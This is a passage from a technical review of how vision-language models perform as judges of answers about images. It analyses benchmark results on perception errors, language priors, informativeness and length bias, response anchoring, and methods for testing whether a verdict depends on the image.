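| Model | Filtered pairs | Random pairs from the same sources | Reasoning pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 38.4 | 4.8 | 35.8 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 46.3 | 4.0 | 41.6 |
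| InternVL2-8B | 61.7 | 32.7 | 41.0 |
| Molmo-7B | 68.5 | 37.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 74.7 | 33.5 | 48.9 |

Without the filter, the order reverses, and all five models make more mistakes on reasoning. This does not show that reasoning is the bottleneck either, because some of the random pairs contain planted errors that are easy to spot, while the reasoning answers came from strong models. A fair comparison would put both kinds of pair through the same filter.

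The reasoning pairs also require a lot of perception. Li and colleagues took their MathVerse problems from the subsets that depend most on the diagram, so a judge can fail one of these pairs by misreading an angle. A 41.8% error rate also doesn't indicate robust reasoning, since guessing would produce 50%.

### A different ranking in Multimodal RewardBench

Yasunaga and colleagues saw the most room for improvement elsewhere, in reasoning and safety. Their Multimodal RewardBench covers six areas with 5,211 pairs, although the paper's conclusion gives 5,150. Paid experts labelled the 2,421 pairs of long answers. For the rest, including code, safety and short-answer questions, the team used the correct answers from the source datasets. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the three best judges, which each scored about 72% overall.

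| Area | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-answer visual questions | 85.6 | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Safety: bias | 76.8 | 94.5 | 74.8 |
| Knowledge | 73.9 | 66.3 | 72.0 |
| Reasoning: mathematics | 68.6 | 68.9 | 67.6 |
| General preference | 67.8 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Reasoning: coding | 65.1 | 55.5 | 62.1 |
| General correctness | 62.6 | 63.5 | 62.6 |
| Safety: toxicity | 60.6 | 58.2 | 58.8 |

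The short-answer questions come closest to a test of plain perception. They cover objects, positions and scenes, and the rejected answer is a wrong option or number. The judges did best on these questions, which suggests that they can read ordinary images.

But the same judges scored only about 63% on general correctness, where they had to tell a correct long description or reply from one with a factual, visual or reasoning mistake. Both areas require looking at the image, but they differ in how much text surrounds the mistake, which may matter as much as whether the mistake is visual. Noisier labels could also explain part of the drop, since all three annotators agreed on correctness only about 75% of the time.

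The reasoning area also involves perception. In the coding pairs, a judge has to compare a program with a picture of the chart it should draw, or LaTeX source with a screenshot of an equation. Some safety failures, however, have little to do with perception or reasoning. When asked whether a person in a photograph is rich or poor, a model should reply that this is unclear. Llama-3.2-11B chose that reply over an unwarranted guess in only 20.9% of the bias pairs.

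Neither benchmark can determine which skill limits judges. Experiments on the models themselves are more informative because they can show where visual information is lost between the encoder and the answer.

### What the encoder loses

The language model can't use visual information that the encoder discards. If the encoder $f$ turns two different images $x_1$ and $x_2$ into the same vectors, so that $f(x_1) = f(x_2)$, the language model receives identical input and can't tell the images apart, however long it reasons. If the vectors are very similar, the language model has to detect a small difference that it may not have learned to use in training.

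The best-known test of this problem is MMVP, a 2024 benchmark by Tong and colleagues. It uses pairs of images that look clearly different to people but that CLIP, a widely used encoder, maps to similar vectors. The VLMs of the time often failed to answer questions about those differences. These failures link the models' mistakes to the encoder, but they do not prove that the vectors lacked the information altogether. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) lists MMVP among the benchmarks that current models have largely saturated.

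More recently, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *BaseRSI*, took Qwen3.8-27B, an open VLM, and altered the layer that turns image patches into vectors so that it treated every image as if it had been enlarged. Enlarging an image adds no information, but accuracy rose from 39.1% to 58.9% on BabyVision, a test of visual skills that people acquire before they can speak. When the team put the finer view into later layers instead, accuracy was 38.3%, no better than the original. So for these tasks, much of the visual detail was lost when the model turned patches into vectors, because each patch covered too much of the image.

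The size of the effect depends on the task. The finer view added 4.2 points on CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and 1.8 points on BLINK, a broader perception test. Each score comes from 128 questions.

### Language priors that override the image

A VLM also learns from its training text to expect chickens to have two legs and the Adidas logo to have three stripes. Researchers call such expectations language priors. They help when an image is blurred but can mislead the model when the image shows something unusual.

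*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested vision language models on altered images of familiar things. The images showed birds with a third leg, dogs with a fifth, logos with an extra stripe, flags with missing stars, and game boards with rows added or removed. The questions were neutral, such as how many legs the animal has. Five leading models of early 2025 answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers gave the familiar number, which was now wrong. Their accuracy on animal legs was 2.12%.

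The 17.05% average overstates the models' ability because it includes a set of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which they scored 50.87%, about what guessing would produce. The other six subjects average 11.4%.

To find out whether the encoders had missed the extra legs, Vo and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the encoders' output vectors. It counted legs with 95.26% accuracy, so the encoders had captured the information and the VLMs lost it afterwards. Outsiders can't access the encoders of the five commercial models, so the probe presumably used those of other VLMs. Kumar and colleagues cite a separate study in which VLMs did far worse on visual tasks than their own encoders because they relied too heavily on language priors.

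Another experiment separates the prior from ordinary miscounting. Vo and colleagues removed the background from the altered images, which made the subject harder to recognise as something familiar. The average results changed as follows.

| Answers (%) | With background | Without background |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17.05 | 38.14 |
| Wrong, matching the familiar number | 75.70 | 35.12 |
| Wrong in another way | 7.25 | 26.74 |

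The share of answers that followed the prior fell by about 41 points, but only half of that drop became correct answers. The rest became different mistakes. The models often miscounted even when they no longer gave the expected number, a second weakness that had been hard to see while their answers followed the prior. Small details probably contributed to the errors too, since accuracy was 0.44% on car logos, which take up little of the picture, and 17.57% on shoe logos.

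Telling the models to double-check or to rely only on the image helped very little. Longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40% on a subset of the questions, but beyond that point, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy.

The prior misleads newer models less often. On 128 questions from this benchmark, Zhang, Dong and colleagues measured 74.7% for Qwen3.8-27B, 62.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 50.8% for GPT-6 Luna. Their selection of questions may be easier than the original set, but such a large difference probably reflects real progress. Qwen3.8-27B reached 78.4% with the finer view and 91.1% when the team also wrote a counting procedure into its later layers. The visual input was the same in both cases, so the additional correct answers came from information that was already in the model but had not been used.

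### Attention to the image as the text grows

Visual information can also fade while the model writes. At each step, an attention head distributes weights that sum to 1 over all the tokens so far, and a token with a larger weight contributes more to the next computation. If token $i$ has the score $s_i$, the share of the weight that goes to the image tokens $I$, as opposed to the text tokens $T$, is

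$$A_I = \frac{\sum_{i \in I} e^{s_i}}{\sum_{i \in I} e^{s_i} + \sum_{j \in T} e^{s_j}}.$$

If all tokens had equal attention scores, 256 image tokens would receive 46% of the attention weight alongside 300 text tokens, but 15% alongside 1,500. This is a particular concern for judges because they usually give their verdict at the end, when the text is longest.

A model may lose no image information even as the share of attention on image tokens falls. In practice, attention scores are far from equal, and a head can give one relevant image token a high score however much text surrounds it. The model may also have copied the relevant image information into the vectors of its text tokens in earlier layers.

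The same ambiguity affects experiments that remove image tokens. Kumar and colleagues cite FastV, which discards half of the visual tokens after the model's second layer with almost no loss of accuracy, and LLaVA-Mini, which reduces 576 visual tokens to one. They read these results as signs that visual information stops flowing early, but redundancy explains the results at least as well. Dozens of patches of blue sky contain the same information, so dropping most of them loses nothing. LLaVA-Mini merges the visual content into the text tokens before it compresses the image, so the content survives in those tokens. Average scores can't distinguish neglect from redundancy, because many benchmark questions need only the coarse features of a picture. Questions about small details would test the difference better.

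Kumar and colleagues also cite a finding that a model that invents objects in a long caption will often deny that they are there when asked directly. Fading attention could explain this, but so could language priors, since a long caption gives the model more text to continue with a plausible phrase.

If a judge's attention to the images fades as it writes, it should do better when it describes them first. Kumar and colleagues tried this with an untrained Qwen3-VL model on 500 pairs from each of two tasks in Multimodal RewardBench 2. The instruction to observe first raised accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on reasoning. This evidence is weak, because the standard error of each difference would be about 3 points if the two runs were independent. Both prompts were tested on the same pairs, which probably makes the evidence somewhat stronger than that. The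 new prompt also told the judge to list each answer's claims and check them one by one, which could help even if attention never faded.

### Basic perception in current models

Several groups have recently tested VLMs on visual questions that people find easy. The models in these tests answer questions rather than judge answers, but a judge that can't count the rings in a picture has no sound basis for choosing between two answers that give different counts.

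Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 short-answer questions for *HumanSightBench*. Three annotators had to solve each one correctly, and the team dropped questions that a model could answer without the image. They gave eight models three attempts at each question and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. The table shows results in percent for three of the models.

| Ability | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen-3.8-Max | GPT-6 Astra |
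|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing lines | 28.0 | 80.0 | 84.0 |
| Mirror images | 50.0 | 78.1 | 79.7 |
| Reading charts | 55.8 | 67.4 | 78.7 |
| Colour | 37.2 | 69.2 | 65.4 |
| Transcribing text content | 16.8 | 42.3 | 45.3 |
| Counting | 10.7 | 22.9 | 27.5 |
| All questions | 37.2 | 63.9 | 65.6 |

The scoring rule is lenient because it gives a judge three attempts, while developers often run a judge only once. A score of 65.6% over three attempts means that the average accuracy of a single attempt is between 21.9% and 65.6%.

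Some of these weaknesses can shrink quickly. Line tracing rose from 28% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 84% with GPT-6 Astra. Counting improved much less. One picture contained 106 rings of a certain colour, and four models, given three attempts each, gave totals ranging from 16 to 171.

Language priors also still cause misreadings. When a comic's speech bubble contained the made-up word "cirto", all four models read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on every attempt. A judge that misreads text this way would prefer an answer that corrects a misspelled sign over one that transcribes it faithfully.

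Su and colleagues caution that a wrong answer may come from a misunderstood question, faulty reasoning or a mistake by the model that graded the answers. After validating the questions, they removed those that models already answered reliably. Their scores therefore cover only the harder questions and, like VL-RewardBench's, don't measure how often a model misreads an ordinary picture.

Zhang, Tao and colleagues tested models on tasks that no one can solve at a glance, such as following a rope through a tangle or counting the closed loops in it. The answer depends on shapes and positions too irregular to describe in a sentence, so a model has to keep returning to the image. Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 questions. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, got nine right, or 10.6%, and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 got three right. AI agents that could write and run their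 own image-processing code scored between 24.7% and 50.6%, but often failed to notice when the code went wrong. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra, and the rapid improvement in line tracing suggests these scores may already be out of date.

The number of items in a picture also affects accuracy. *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025) tested models on images of circles, triangles and other simple shapes, and every model became less accurate as the problems grew larger.

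Across these tests, the most persistent errors involve counting many items and reading text that differs from what the context suggests. Both matter for judging, but they account for a minority of the mistakes in VL-RewardBench. Counting makes up only 60 of the 895 tags, and misread text is one of several kinds of recognition error. Most of the mistakes concern whether an object is present at all, which none of the 21 abilities in HumanSightBench specifically tests. Weak visual perception is a good explanation for why a judge accepts a count of 98 rings when there are 106, but not for why it accepts a description of a dog in an empty room.

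## Why judges prefer wrong answers they could have caught

Sometimes a model correctly says that a picture shows an empty room, but when it judges answers about the same picture, it prefers the one that describes a dog there. It could read the image well enough to reject that answer.

### Judges that contradict their own readings

In the park example from Zou and colleagues, the judge preferred an invented name to the correct reply that no name was visible, although the same model gave the correct reply when asked directly. Human annotators using the same criteria as the judge chose the correct answer.

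To answer the direct question, the model has to search the picture for a name, and it finds none. The comparison prompt already includes a name and a claim about where it appears, so the model can write a plausible verdict without checking the bench.

In another case, the judge was Phi-4-multimodal, a small open model from Microsoft, and the picture showed a black cat on a black laptop. The judge preferred a description that called the laptop silver, and even praised the contrast between the cat and the laptop. In its own description of the picture, the model called the laptop black.

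A third case is less clear. The question was what text was at the top of the left page of an open book. One answer gave the correct title. The other put the title on the right page and mistook a photo caption for the text at the top of the left page. GPT-4o, as the judge, wrote that the title was on the right page and rejected the correct answer, but when asked directly, it placed the title on the left. The judge may not have ignored a correct reading, because its reading during judging matched the wrong answer's.

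Zou and colleagues write that judges often contradict their own direct answers in this way, but they give examples rather than a rate.

### How much the image changes the verdict

To find out how much judges use the picture, Zou and colleagues ran each one with and without it. The image reliance score is the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{IRS} = \Pr\big[f(Q, I, y^c, y^r) = y^c\big] - \Pr\big[f(Q, y^c, y^r) = y^c\big],$$

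where $f$ is the judge's choice, $Q$ the question, $I$ the image, $y^c$ the chosen answer and $y^r$ the rejected one. A score of zero means that the judge is equally accurate without the image.

Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.45% to 65.46% on MLLM-as-a-Judge and from 61.12% to 57.92% on VL-RewardBench. These drops, called image reliance scores, are 0.99 and 3.20 points, or about 77 of 7,756 pairs and 40 of 1,247. The highest score among six models was 4.02 points, for Llama-3.2-90B on VL-RewardBench. LLaVA-1.6-34B was one point more accurate without the image on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

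Zou and colleagues conclude that judges are "nearly blind" to images. Their result does show that a judge can reach most of its usual accuracy from the text alone, but removing an image also changes the task, so the score is an imperfect measure of what the judge looks at. Before testing, they also corrected the labels they considered wrong in both benchmarks, so their accuracies are hard to compare with other published figures.

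### Informativeness bias

The text can predict the human label because people often prefer the more informative answer. Zou and colleagues call an answer informative if it adds explanations, facts, context or examples to a minimal reply. They had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image, and told it to ignore correctness. On 100 pairs from each benchmark, human annotators agreed with its choice 91% and 94% of the time.

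These labels divide the pairs into two groups. In one, the human-preferred answer is also the more informative one. In the other, people preferred the less informative answer, presumably because the richer one was wrong. Informativeness bias is the judge's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second:

$$\text{IB} = \text{Acc}(y^c \text{ more informative}) - \text{Acc}(y^c \text{ less informative}).$$

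The table gives results on MLLM-as-a-Judge in percent. Length bias is the equivalent difference between pairs whose better answer is longer and pairs whose better answer is shorter.

| Judge | Better answer is more informative | Better answer is less informative | Informativeness bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 32.9 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 26.7 |
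| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 9.9 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 19.3 |

In nearly three quarters of the pairs where the better answer was the less informative one, GPT-4o chose the answer that people had rejected. That is far more often than chance, so something in those answers must have led the model to choose them.

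The preference is easy to miss in the overall score because the more informative answer is better in 68% of the pairs. A program that always picked it, without looking at the image or checking any facts, would score 68%, slightly more than GPT-4o's 66.5%. When Zou and colleagues balanced the two groups, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%. GPT-4o's two scores in the table, 85.3 and 26.3, average 55.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash does somewhat better, at 59.6.

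Zou and colleagues regard the balanced figure as closer to the judges' real performance. Whether they are right depends on how often the richer answer is wrong in actual use, and nothing suggests that this happens half the time. The balanced figure is more useful for measuring how much a judge improves on always picking the richer answer.

The method has two other weaknesses. GPT-4o supplied the informativeness labels and was also one of the judges, so its preferences partly determined how the pairs were divided. This may have raised its measured bias, but it can't explain the whole effect, because LLaVA-1.6-34B and Llama-3.2-90B had biases of 60.2 and 52.9 points. The division also assumes that people who chose the less informative answer did so because it was correct. Some may have wanted a short reply to a simple question. In those cases, the judge would have disagreed with the annotators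 because its preferences differed from theirs, not because it missed a false claim.

The image partly counteracts the bias. Image reliance scores were higher on pairs where the richer answer was worse, for every model on both benchmarks, and informativeness bias grew by up to 18.6 points when judges could not see the image. So judges use the image when it contradicts the richer answer, but usually not enough to change the verdict.

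### Informativeness and length

More informative answers are usually longer, so a judge might just be rewarding length. Zou and colleagues argue against this on the grounds that every judge shows less length bias than informativeness bias. They put the gap at about 30 points or more in their text, but in the figures above it ranges from 10 points for Phi-4-multimodal to 31 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

They also ran a more direct test. GPT-4o lengthened the shorter answer in each pair by repeating or padding its content, without adding information, and the team kept only the pairs whose lengths then differed by at most five words. The table shows informativeness bias, in percentage points, before and after this change.

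| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 → 44.6 | 58.6 → 45.5 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 52.9 → 40.2 | 55.4 → 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.2 → 36.7 | 60.6 → 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 → 33.7 | 31.6 → 26.0 |

Most of the bias remained, so length explains at most part of it. The remaining figures may be somewhat too high, though, because padding made the shorter answers repetitive. If the shorter answer was the correct one, the judge may have rejected it for its repetition.

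The experiment doesn't establish Zou and colleagues' further claim that informativeness bias is the root cause of length bias. Length has an effect of its own. When Chen and colleagues lengthened answers without changing their meaning, GPT-4V raised its scores. Developers who cut all answers to the same length will leave a large part of the problem in place.

### Misperception and response anchoring

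Informativeness bias describes which answers mislead a judge, but not whether the judge could have read the relevant part of the image. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried to measure this by having a model edit correct answers in two ways. One edit changed a visual detail, such as a colour, a number or a position, and left the reasoning intact. The other damaged the reasoning as well.

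In the rowing boat example, a correct answer might be that four boats are tied up with two ropes each, making eight ropes. The first kind of edit would change this to five boats with two ropes each, making ten ropes. The second might keep the five boats and two ropes each but give a total of seven. A judge can reject the seven-rope answer by checking the multiplication, but it needs the photograph to reject the ten-rope answer.

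The judges identified the correct answer more than 80% of the time when the alternative had both kinds of error. When the alternative had only the visual error, their accuracy fell by more than 10%. High accuracy when both errors are present is therefore poor evidence that a judge checks the image.

Park and colleagues then divided the judges' mistakes on the purely visual errors into two groups. A judge made a mistake if it scored the false answer at least as high as the correct one. They also asked the judge the original question directly. They attributed the mistake to misperception if the judge got that question wrong too, and to response anchoring if it answered correctly, meaning that it had accepted the false answer's description of the image although it could read the image correctly.

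| Judge | Correct verdicts | Misperception | Response anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |

Response anchoring accounts for 54% of the mistakes made by Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 60% of those by Flex-Judge-VL-7B, an open model trained for judging. If this breakdown is right, perfect vision would reduce Qwen2.5-VL-7B's error rate from 30.5% to about 16% at best. This is why Park and colleagues and Zou and colleagues proposed fixes that make the judge compare answers with the image, instead of improving its vision alone.

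Both judges are small, and a model planted the visual errors. Errors that a strong VLM makes on its own may be harder to see, which would raise the share of judging mistakes caused by misperception.

### Whether a direct question shows what the judge saw

The division depends on the judge having read the image correctly while judging whenever it can answer the question correctly on its own. This assumption can fail in several ways.

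A model may answer the direct question correctly by guessing, so some of the errors that Park and colleagues attribute to response anchoring may be due to misperception. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B guessed right in a quarter of the cases in which it had misread the image, the share of its verdicts attributed to misperception would rise from 14.0% to 18.7%, and the share attributed to anchoring would fall from 16.4% to 11.7%. If it guessed right in half of those cases, the shares would be 28.0% and 2.4%. Lucky guesses are less likely on open questions than on multiple-choice ones, but a model can often guess a common colour or a small number.

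A model's reading of an image can also vary from one run to the next. A model that reads a detail correctly four times out of five, independently each time, will be right when asked about the detail and wrong when judging in 16% of cases, even without anchoring. That is about the rate measured for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But such a model would fail both times in only 4% of cases, well below the measured 14.0%, so random variation can't be the whole explanation. Repeating both the question and the judgment several times would distinguish unstable readings from consistent anchoring.

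The opposite error is also possible. If a model sees the image correctly but makes a reasoning mistake in its direct answer, the method would count its wrong verdict as misperception.

The candidate answers may also change what the model reads in the picture, as they seem to have done with the title in the open book. Zheng and colleagues observed something similar in text judges, when GPT-4 misgraded a math problem that it could solve alone. In such a case, the model's direct answer is a fair measure of what it can see but a poor measure of what it saw as a judge. Response anchoring covers both cases where the answers distort the judge's reading and cases where the judge reads the picture correctly but disregards that reading. The judge could have caught the mistake in both cases, but the fixes differ. Looking at the picture before seeing the answers might improve a distorted reading, but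 it might not stop the judge from disregarding a correct one.

*See, Think, Use* (2026) points out that common tests, such as adding a leg to an animal, show that a model ignored or misread an image, but not which. It proposes comparing pairs of images that differ in a relevant detail and taking into account how the model reads each one. So far, this protocol covers models that answer questions, not judges.

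### MM-JudgeBias

Another way around the problem is to make the visual evidence so obvious that judges are unlikely to misperceive it. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) gave judges an answer to score from 1 to 10 and then changed the input, for example by replacing the photograph with a black rectangle, which a judge can detect without strong visual perception.

The benchmark contains 1,804 samples built from 29 existing benchmarks. Its nine bias types fall into two groups that require opposite reactions. In five of them, Lee and colleagues remove the question or the image, or replace one with an unrelated one, and the score should drop. Bias-Deviation measures how far it does:

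$$\text{BD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\max(y - \hat{y},\, 0)}{y - 1}\right],$$

where $y$ is the original score and $\hat{y}$ the score after the change. If a judge gave an answer 9 points and then gives it 5 with the black image, the value is 4/8, or 0.5. It would be 1 if the score dropped to the minimum of 1 point, and 0 if the score stayed at 9. The formula leaves out answers that scored 1 to begin with, because they can't drop any further.

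The other four changes should not affect the score, and Bias-Conformity measures how stable it is:

$$\text{BC} = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{|y - \hat{y}|}{\max(y - 1,\, 10 - y)}\right].$$

A change from 9 to 8 gives 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. Both measures are ideally 1. Lee and colleagues tested 26 models, some both with and without extended reasoning. The table shows three of the stronger ones, all with reasoning, and the mean over all runs. Developers have since released newer versions of these models.

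| Change to the input | Measure | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | BD | 0.192 | 0.680 | 0.912 | 0.287 |
| No question | BD | 0.211 | 0.589 | 0.278 | 0.317 |
| Black image and no question | BD | 0.200 | 0.917 | 0.988 | 0.547 |
| Unrelated question | BD | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.982 | 0.976 |
| Unrelated image | BD | 0.296 | 0.959 | 0.955 | 0.516 |
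| Caption added to the question | BC | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.936 | 0.856 |
| Unrelated image added to a text-only task | BC | 0.961 | 0.925 | 0.947 | 0.905 |
| Image altered without changing its meaning | BC | 0.867 | 0.842 | 0.889 | 0.835 |
| Related words written on the image | BC | 0.908 | 0.903 | 0.933 | 0.874 |

Nearly every judge detected when the question didn't match the answer, but many failed to detect when the image didn't. GPT-5.1 lowered its scores as far as possible for an unrelated question, but by only 30% of the possible amount for an unrelated image. For a black image, the reduction was 0.192 of the possible amount, equivalent to an answer falling from 9 points to about 7.5. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reacted strongly to both changes, so not all VLMs of that generation share this weakness. Extended reasoning usually helped, but larger models were not always more reliable.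 LLaVA-Critic, an open judge, averaged 0.647 with 7 billion parameters and 0.628 with 72 billion.

The low values for a missing question are harder to interpret. A judge can often infer the question from the answer, and scoring on that basis is not an obvious mistake. The black image is a better test, but the judge had to give a score even though it had nothing to check the answer against. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the test on three judges, this time allowing them to decline to give a score. Qwen3-VL-8B declined in 26.1% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 17.2% and LLaVA-Critic-7B in 6.5%.

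When they left these cases out, the overall averages changed little. GPT-5 mini's, for instance, fell from 0.612 to 0.595. On the three tests with missing inputs, however, Qwen3-VL-8B's average fell from 0.377 to 0.176. Declining is arguably the right response to a black image, so leaving those cases out removes some of the judge's best responses. The forced choice partly explains the low scores in the main results, but most verdicts still came from judges that could have declined and did not.

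The benchmark only tests how judges score single answers. It also contains no subtle contradictions, so a judge could pass by noticing when an image is unrelated, yet still accept the silver laptop.

### Whether models fail to see or fail to weigh what they see

Research on VLMs in general is also divided over whether a model answers wrongly because it lacks the visual information or because it has the information but gives more weight to something else. Researchers call the second case an arbitration failure. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) observes that most remedies, including new encoders, cropping and zooming, assume that the model cannot yet use the relevant evidence.

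*MIRL* (2026) makes a theoretical case for perception as the bottleneck. A VLM typically describes an image first and then reasons from its description. Let $V$ be the image, $D$ the description, $q$ the question and $a$ the answer. Then

$$I(a; V \mid q) \le I(D; V \mid q),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In other words, the answer can't contain more information about the image than the description does. If the description leaves out the fifth boat, no amount of reasoning will bring it back. The inequality strictly holds only if the answer depends on the image through the description alone. A VLM can still attend to the image tokens while it reasons, so *MIRL* offers the argument as an analogy.

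*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian et al., 2026) presents experimental evidence for the other explanation. The researchers showed ten VLMs with 7 to 72 billion parameters 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. To find out whether a model that answered "yellow" had registered the blue, they compared its internal state for the blue banana with its state for an ordinary one. If the model had missed the colour, the two states should be more alike when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

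Six of the ten models showed no statistically significant difference. In three others, the states were further apart when the model was wrong, the opposite of what a perception failure would produce. Only the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B fitted the perception account. Simple classifiers could also identify the colour from early layers about equally well whether the model was right or wrong.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also inserted the internal states from a run with the yellow banana into a run with the blue one. This changed 60% to 84% of the answers from the visible colour to the usual one. The visual information in those layers therefore affects the answer, but the experiment doesn't explain why a model sometimes answers "yellow" when the information about the blue is intact. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.847 between a model's success rate and how far the visible colour outscores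 the usual one in the final layer. That is weak evidence, because the model's answer comes directly from those scores.

These results hold for the colour of a large, obvious object, such as a blue banana, which is visible at almost any resolution. They don't contradict the large gain on visual puzzles that Zhang, Dong and colleagues obtained with a finer view of the image, because a small detail such as an inscription on a bench may be visible only at higher resolution.

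VLMs can also err in the opposite direction, by relying on the image when they should rely on prior knowledge. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), five models were 86% to 96% accurate when the image and prior knowledge agreed. When the two conflicted and the question called for prior knowledge, accuracy fell to between 17.7% and 55.7%, because the models answered from the image.

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) offers a way to reconcile such results. In its model, a VLM adds up the evidence from text and image. With $E_T$ for the strength of the text's evidence, $E_V$ for the image's, $w_T$ and $w_V$ for the weights and $b$ for the model's prior leaning, one can write

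$$\log \frac{P(\text{text's answer})}{P(\text{image's answer})} = b + w_T E_T - w_V E_V.$$

If the text has a strength of 3 and the image a strength of 2, the model follows the text even if it weights both equally and has no prior leaning toward either. The paper concludes that the "blind faith in text" reported in earlier work is largely due to stronger textual evidence, and that a bias toward one source can increase or offset this effect.

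Unlike a model that weighs a document against a picture, a judge has to check the candidate answers themselves, so it should give little weight to their confidence and detail. A model that combines its sources sensibly when answering questions could still judge poorly if it treats the invented inscription on the park bench as evidence of what the picture shows.

Whether perception or reasoning is the larger weakness also depends on the model. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tested 16 models on learning visual concepts from a few examples. It compared giving the model the correct visual attributes with passing the model's own readings of them to a program that reasons perfectly. Gemma 4 31B reached a balanced accuracy of 0.849 with the correct attributes and 0.793 with the program, so perception was its larger problem. But ten of the models reached only 0.46 to 0.69 even with the correct attributes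 in text form, so better vision alone would not have made them reliable.

A model may describe an image correctly and still not base its answer on that description. In *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026), five models were less accurate when the wording strongly suggested an answer, even on items where they had passed every check of the visual evidence. *MM-OPD* (2026) found cases in which a model wrote down the right observation but then reasoned from a distracting one. This may help explain why Kumar and colleagues gained only a few points by telling a judge to describe the images before giving its verdict.

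## How to test whether a verdict depends on the image

A verdict is grounded if it depends on the relevant content of the image. To measure grounding, researchers keep the text fixed, change the image and see whether the verdict changes. Accuracy does not measure grounding, because a judge can reach the right answer from text cues alone, or use the image and still misread it.

### Why accuracy is not enough

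*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) proves that accuracy and grounding can vary independently. A judge that never uses the image can reach any accuracy, up to 100%, if text cues point to the right answer often enough. A judge that reads every image perfectly but then gives the opposite verdict is always wrong, even though all its verdicts depend on the image.

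A judge's accuracy can rise while it gets worse at catching errors. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 judges an image, a question and one proposed answer to accept or reject. Of the 180 answers, 96 were wrong. Gemma 3-27B rejected 39 of the wrong answers and accepted 56 of the 84 correct ones. When each answer came with a chain of reasoning in its favour, and the images stayed the same, it rejected only 31 wrong answers but accepted 76 correct ones. Its accuracy therefore rose from 52.8% (95 of 180) to 59.4% (107 of 180). On average, the reasoning lowered the judges' rejection rate for wrong answers by 13.8 percentage points and their accuracy by less than 2 points.

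### Four ways to change the image

| Change | What a changed verdict shows | Why a verdict may stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | The judge reacts to whether there is an image | The text was enough to reach the same verdict |
| Replace it with a blank | The same, but the prompt keeps its usual format | The text was enough to reach the same verdict |
| Swap in a picture from another question | The judge reacts to what the picture shows | The answer is equally right or wrong for both pictures |
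| Edit it so that the truth flips | The judge reacts to the edited detail, or to marks left by the editing | The judge ignores the image, or it did not read the edited detail correctly |

A verdict can also change at random in any of these tests, so researchers need to know how often it changes when nothing relevant has changed.

Removing an input can also show whether verdicts depend more on the images or the text. *OSReward* tested this on its judges of computer-using agents. The judges receive screenshots and a written record of the agent's reasoning and actions. Removing the written record changed 22.7% of the verdicts, three times as many as any change to the screenshots, and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. This reliance on text is not necessarily a fault, because the record contains information that the last few screenshots may lack, such as what the agent typed.

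Swapping the picture often leaves no correct verdict to compare the judge's verdict with. If an answer says that five boats are tied to a jetty and the new picture shows a kitchen, a perfect judge should reject the answer. But if the answer was already wrong about the original picture, the judge should reject it both times, so an unchanged verdict doesn't show that it ignored the picture. Only an edit that changes whether the answer is correct guarantees that a correct judge will change its verdict.

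### Tests with blank and swapped images

Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blanks for 11 of their judges. They measured how well each judge separated correct from wrong answers with a statistic called discriminability,

$$d' = z(\text{share of wrong answers rejected}) - z(\text{share of correct answers rejected}),$$

where $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A judge that rejects both kinds of answer equally often scores 0, however strict it is. With real images and no explanations, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers and 9.5% of correct ones, which gives about 1.6. The small Qwen3-VL-2B rejected 66.7% and 60.7%, which gives about 0.16, although it caught more of the wrong answers.

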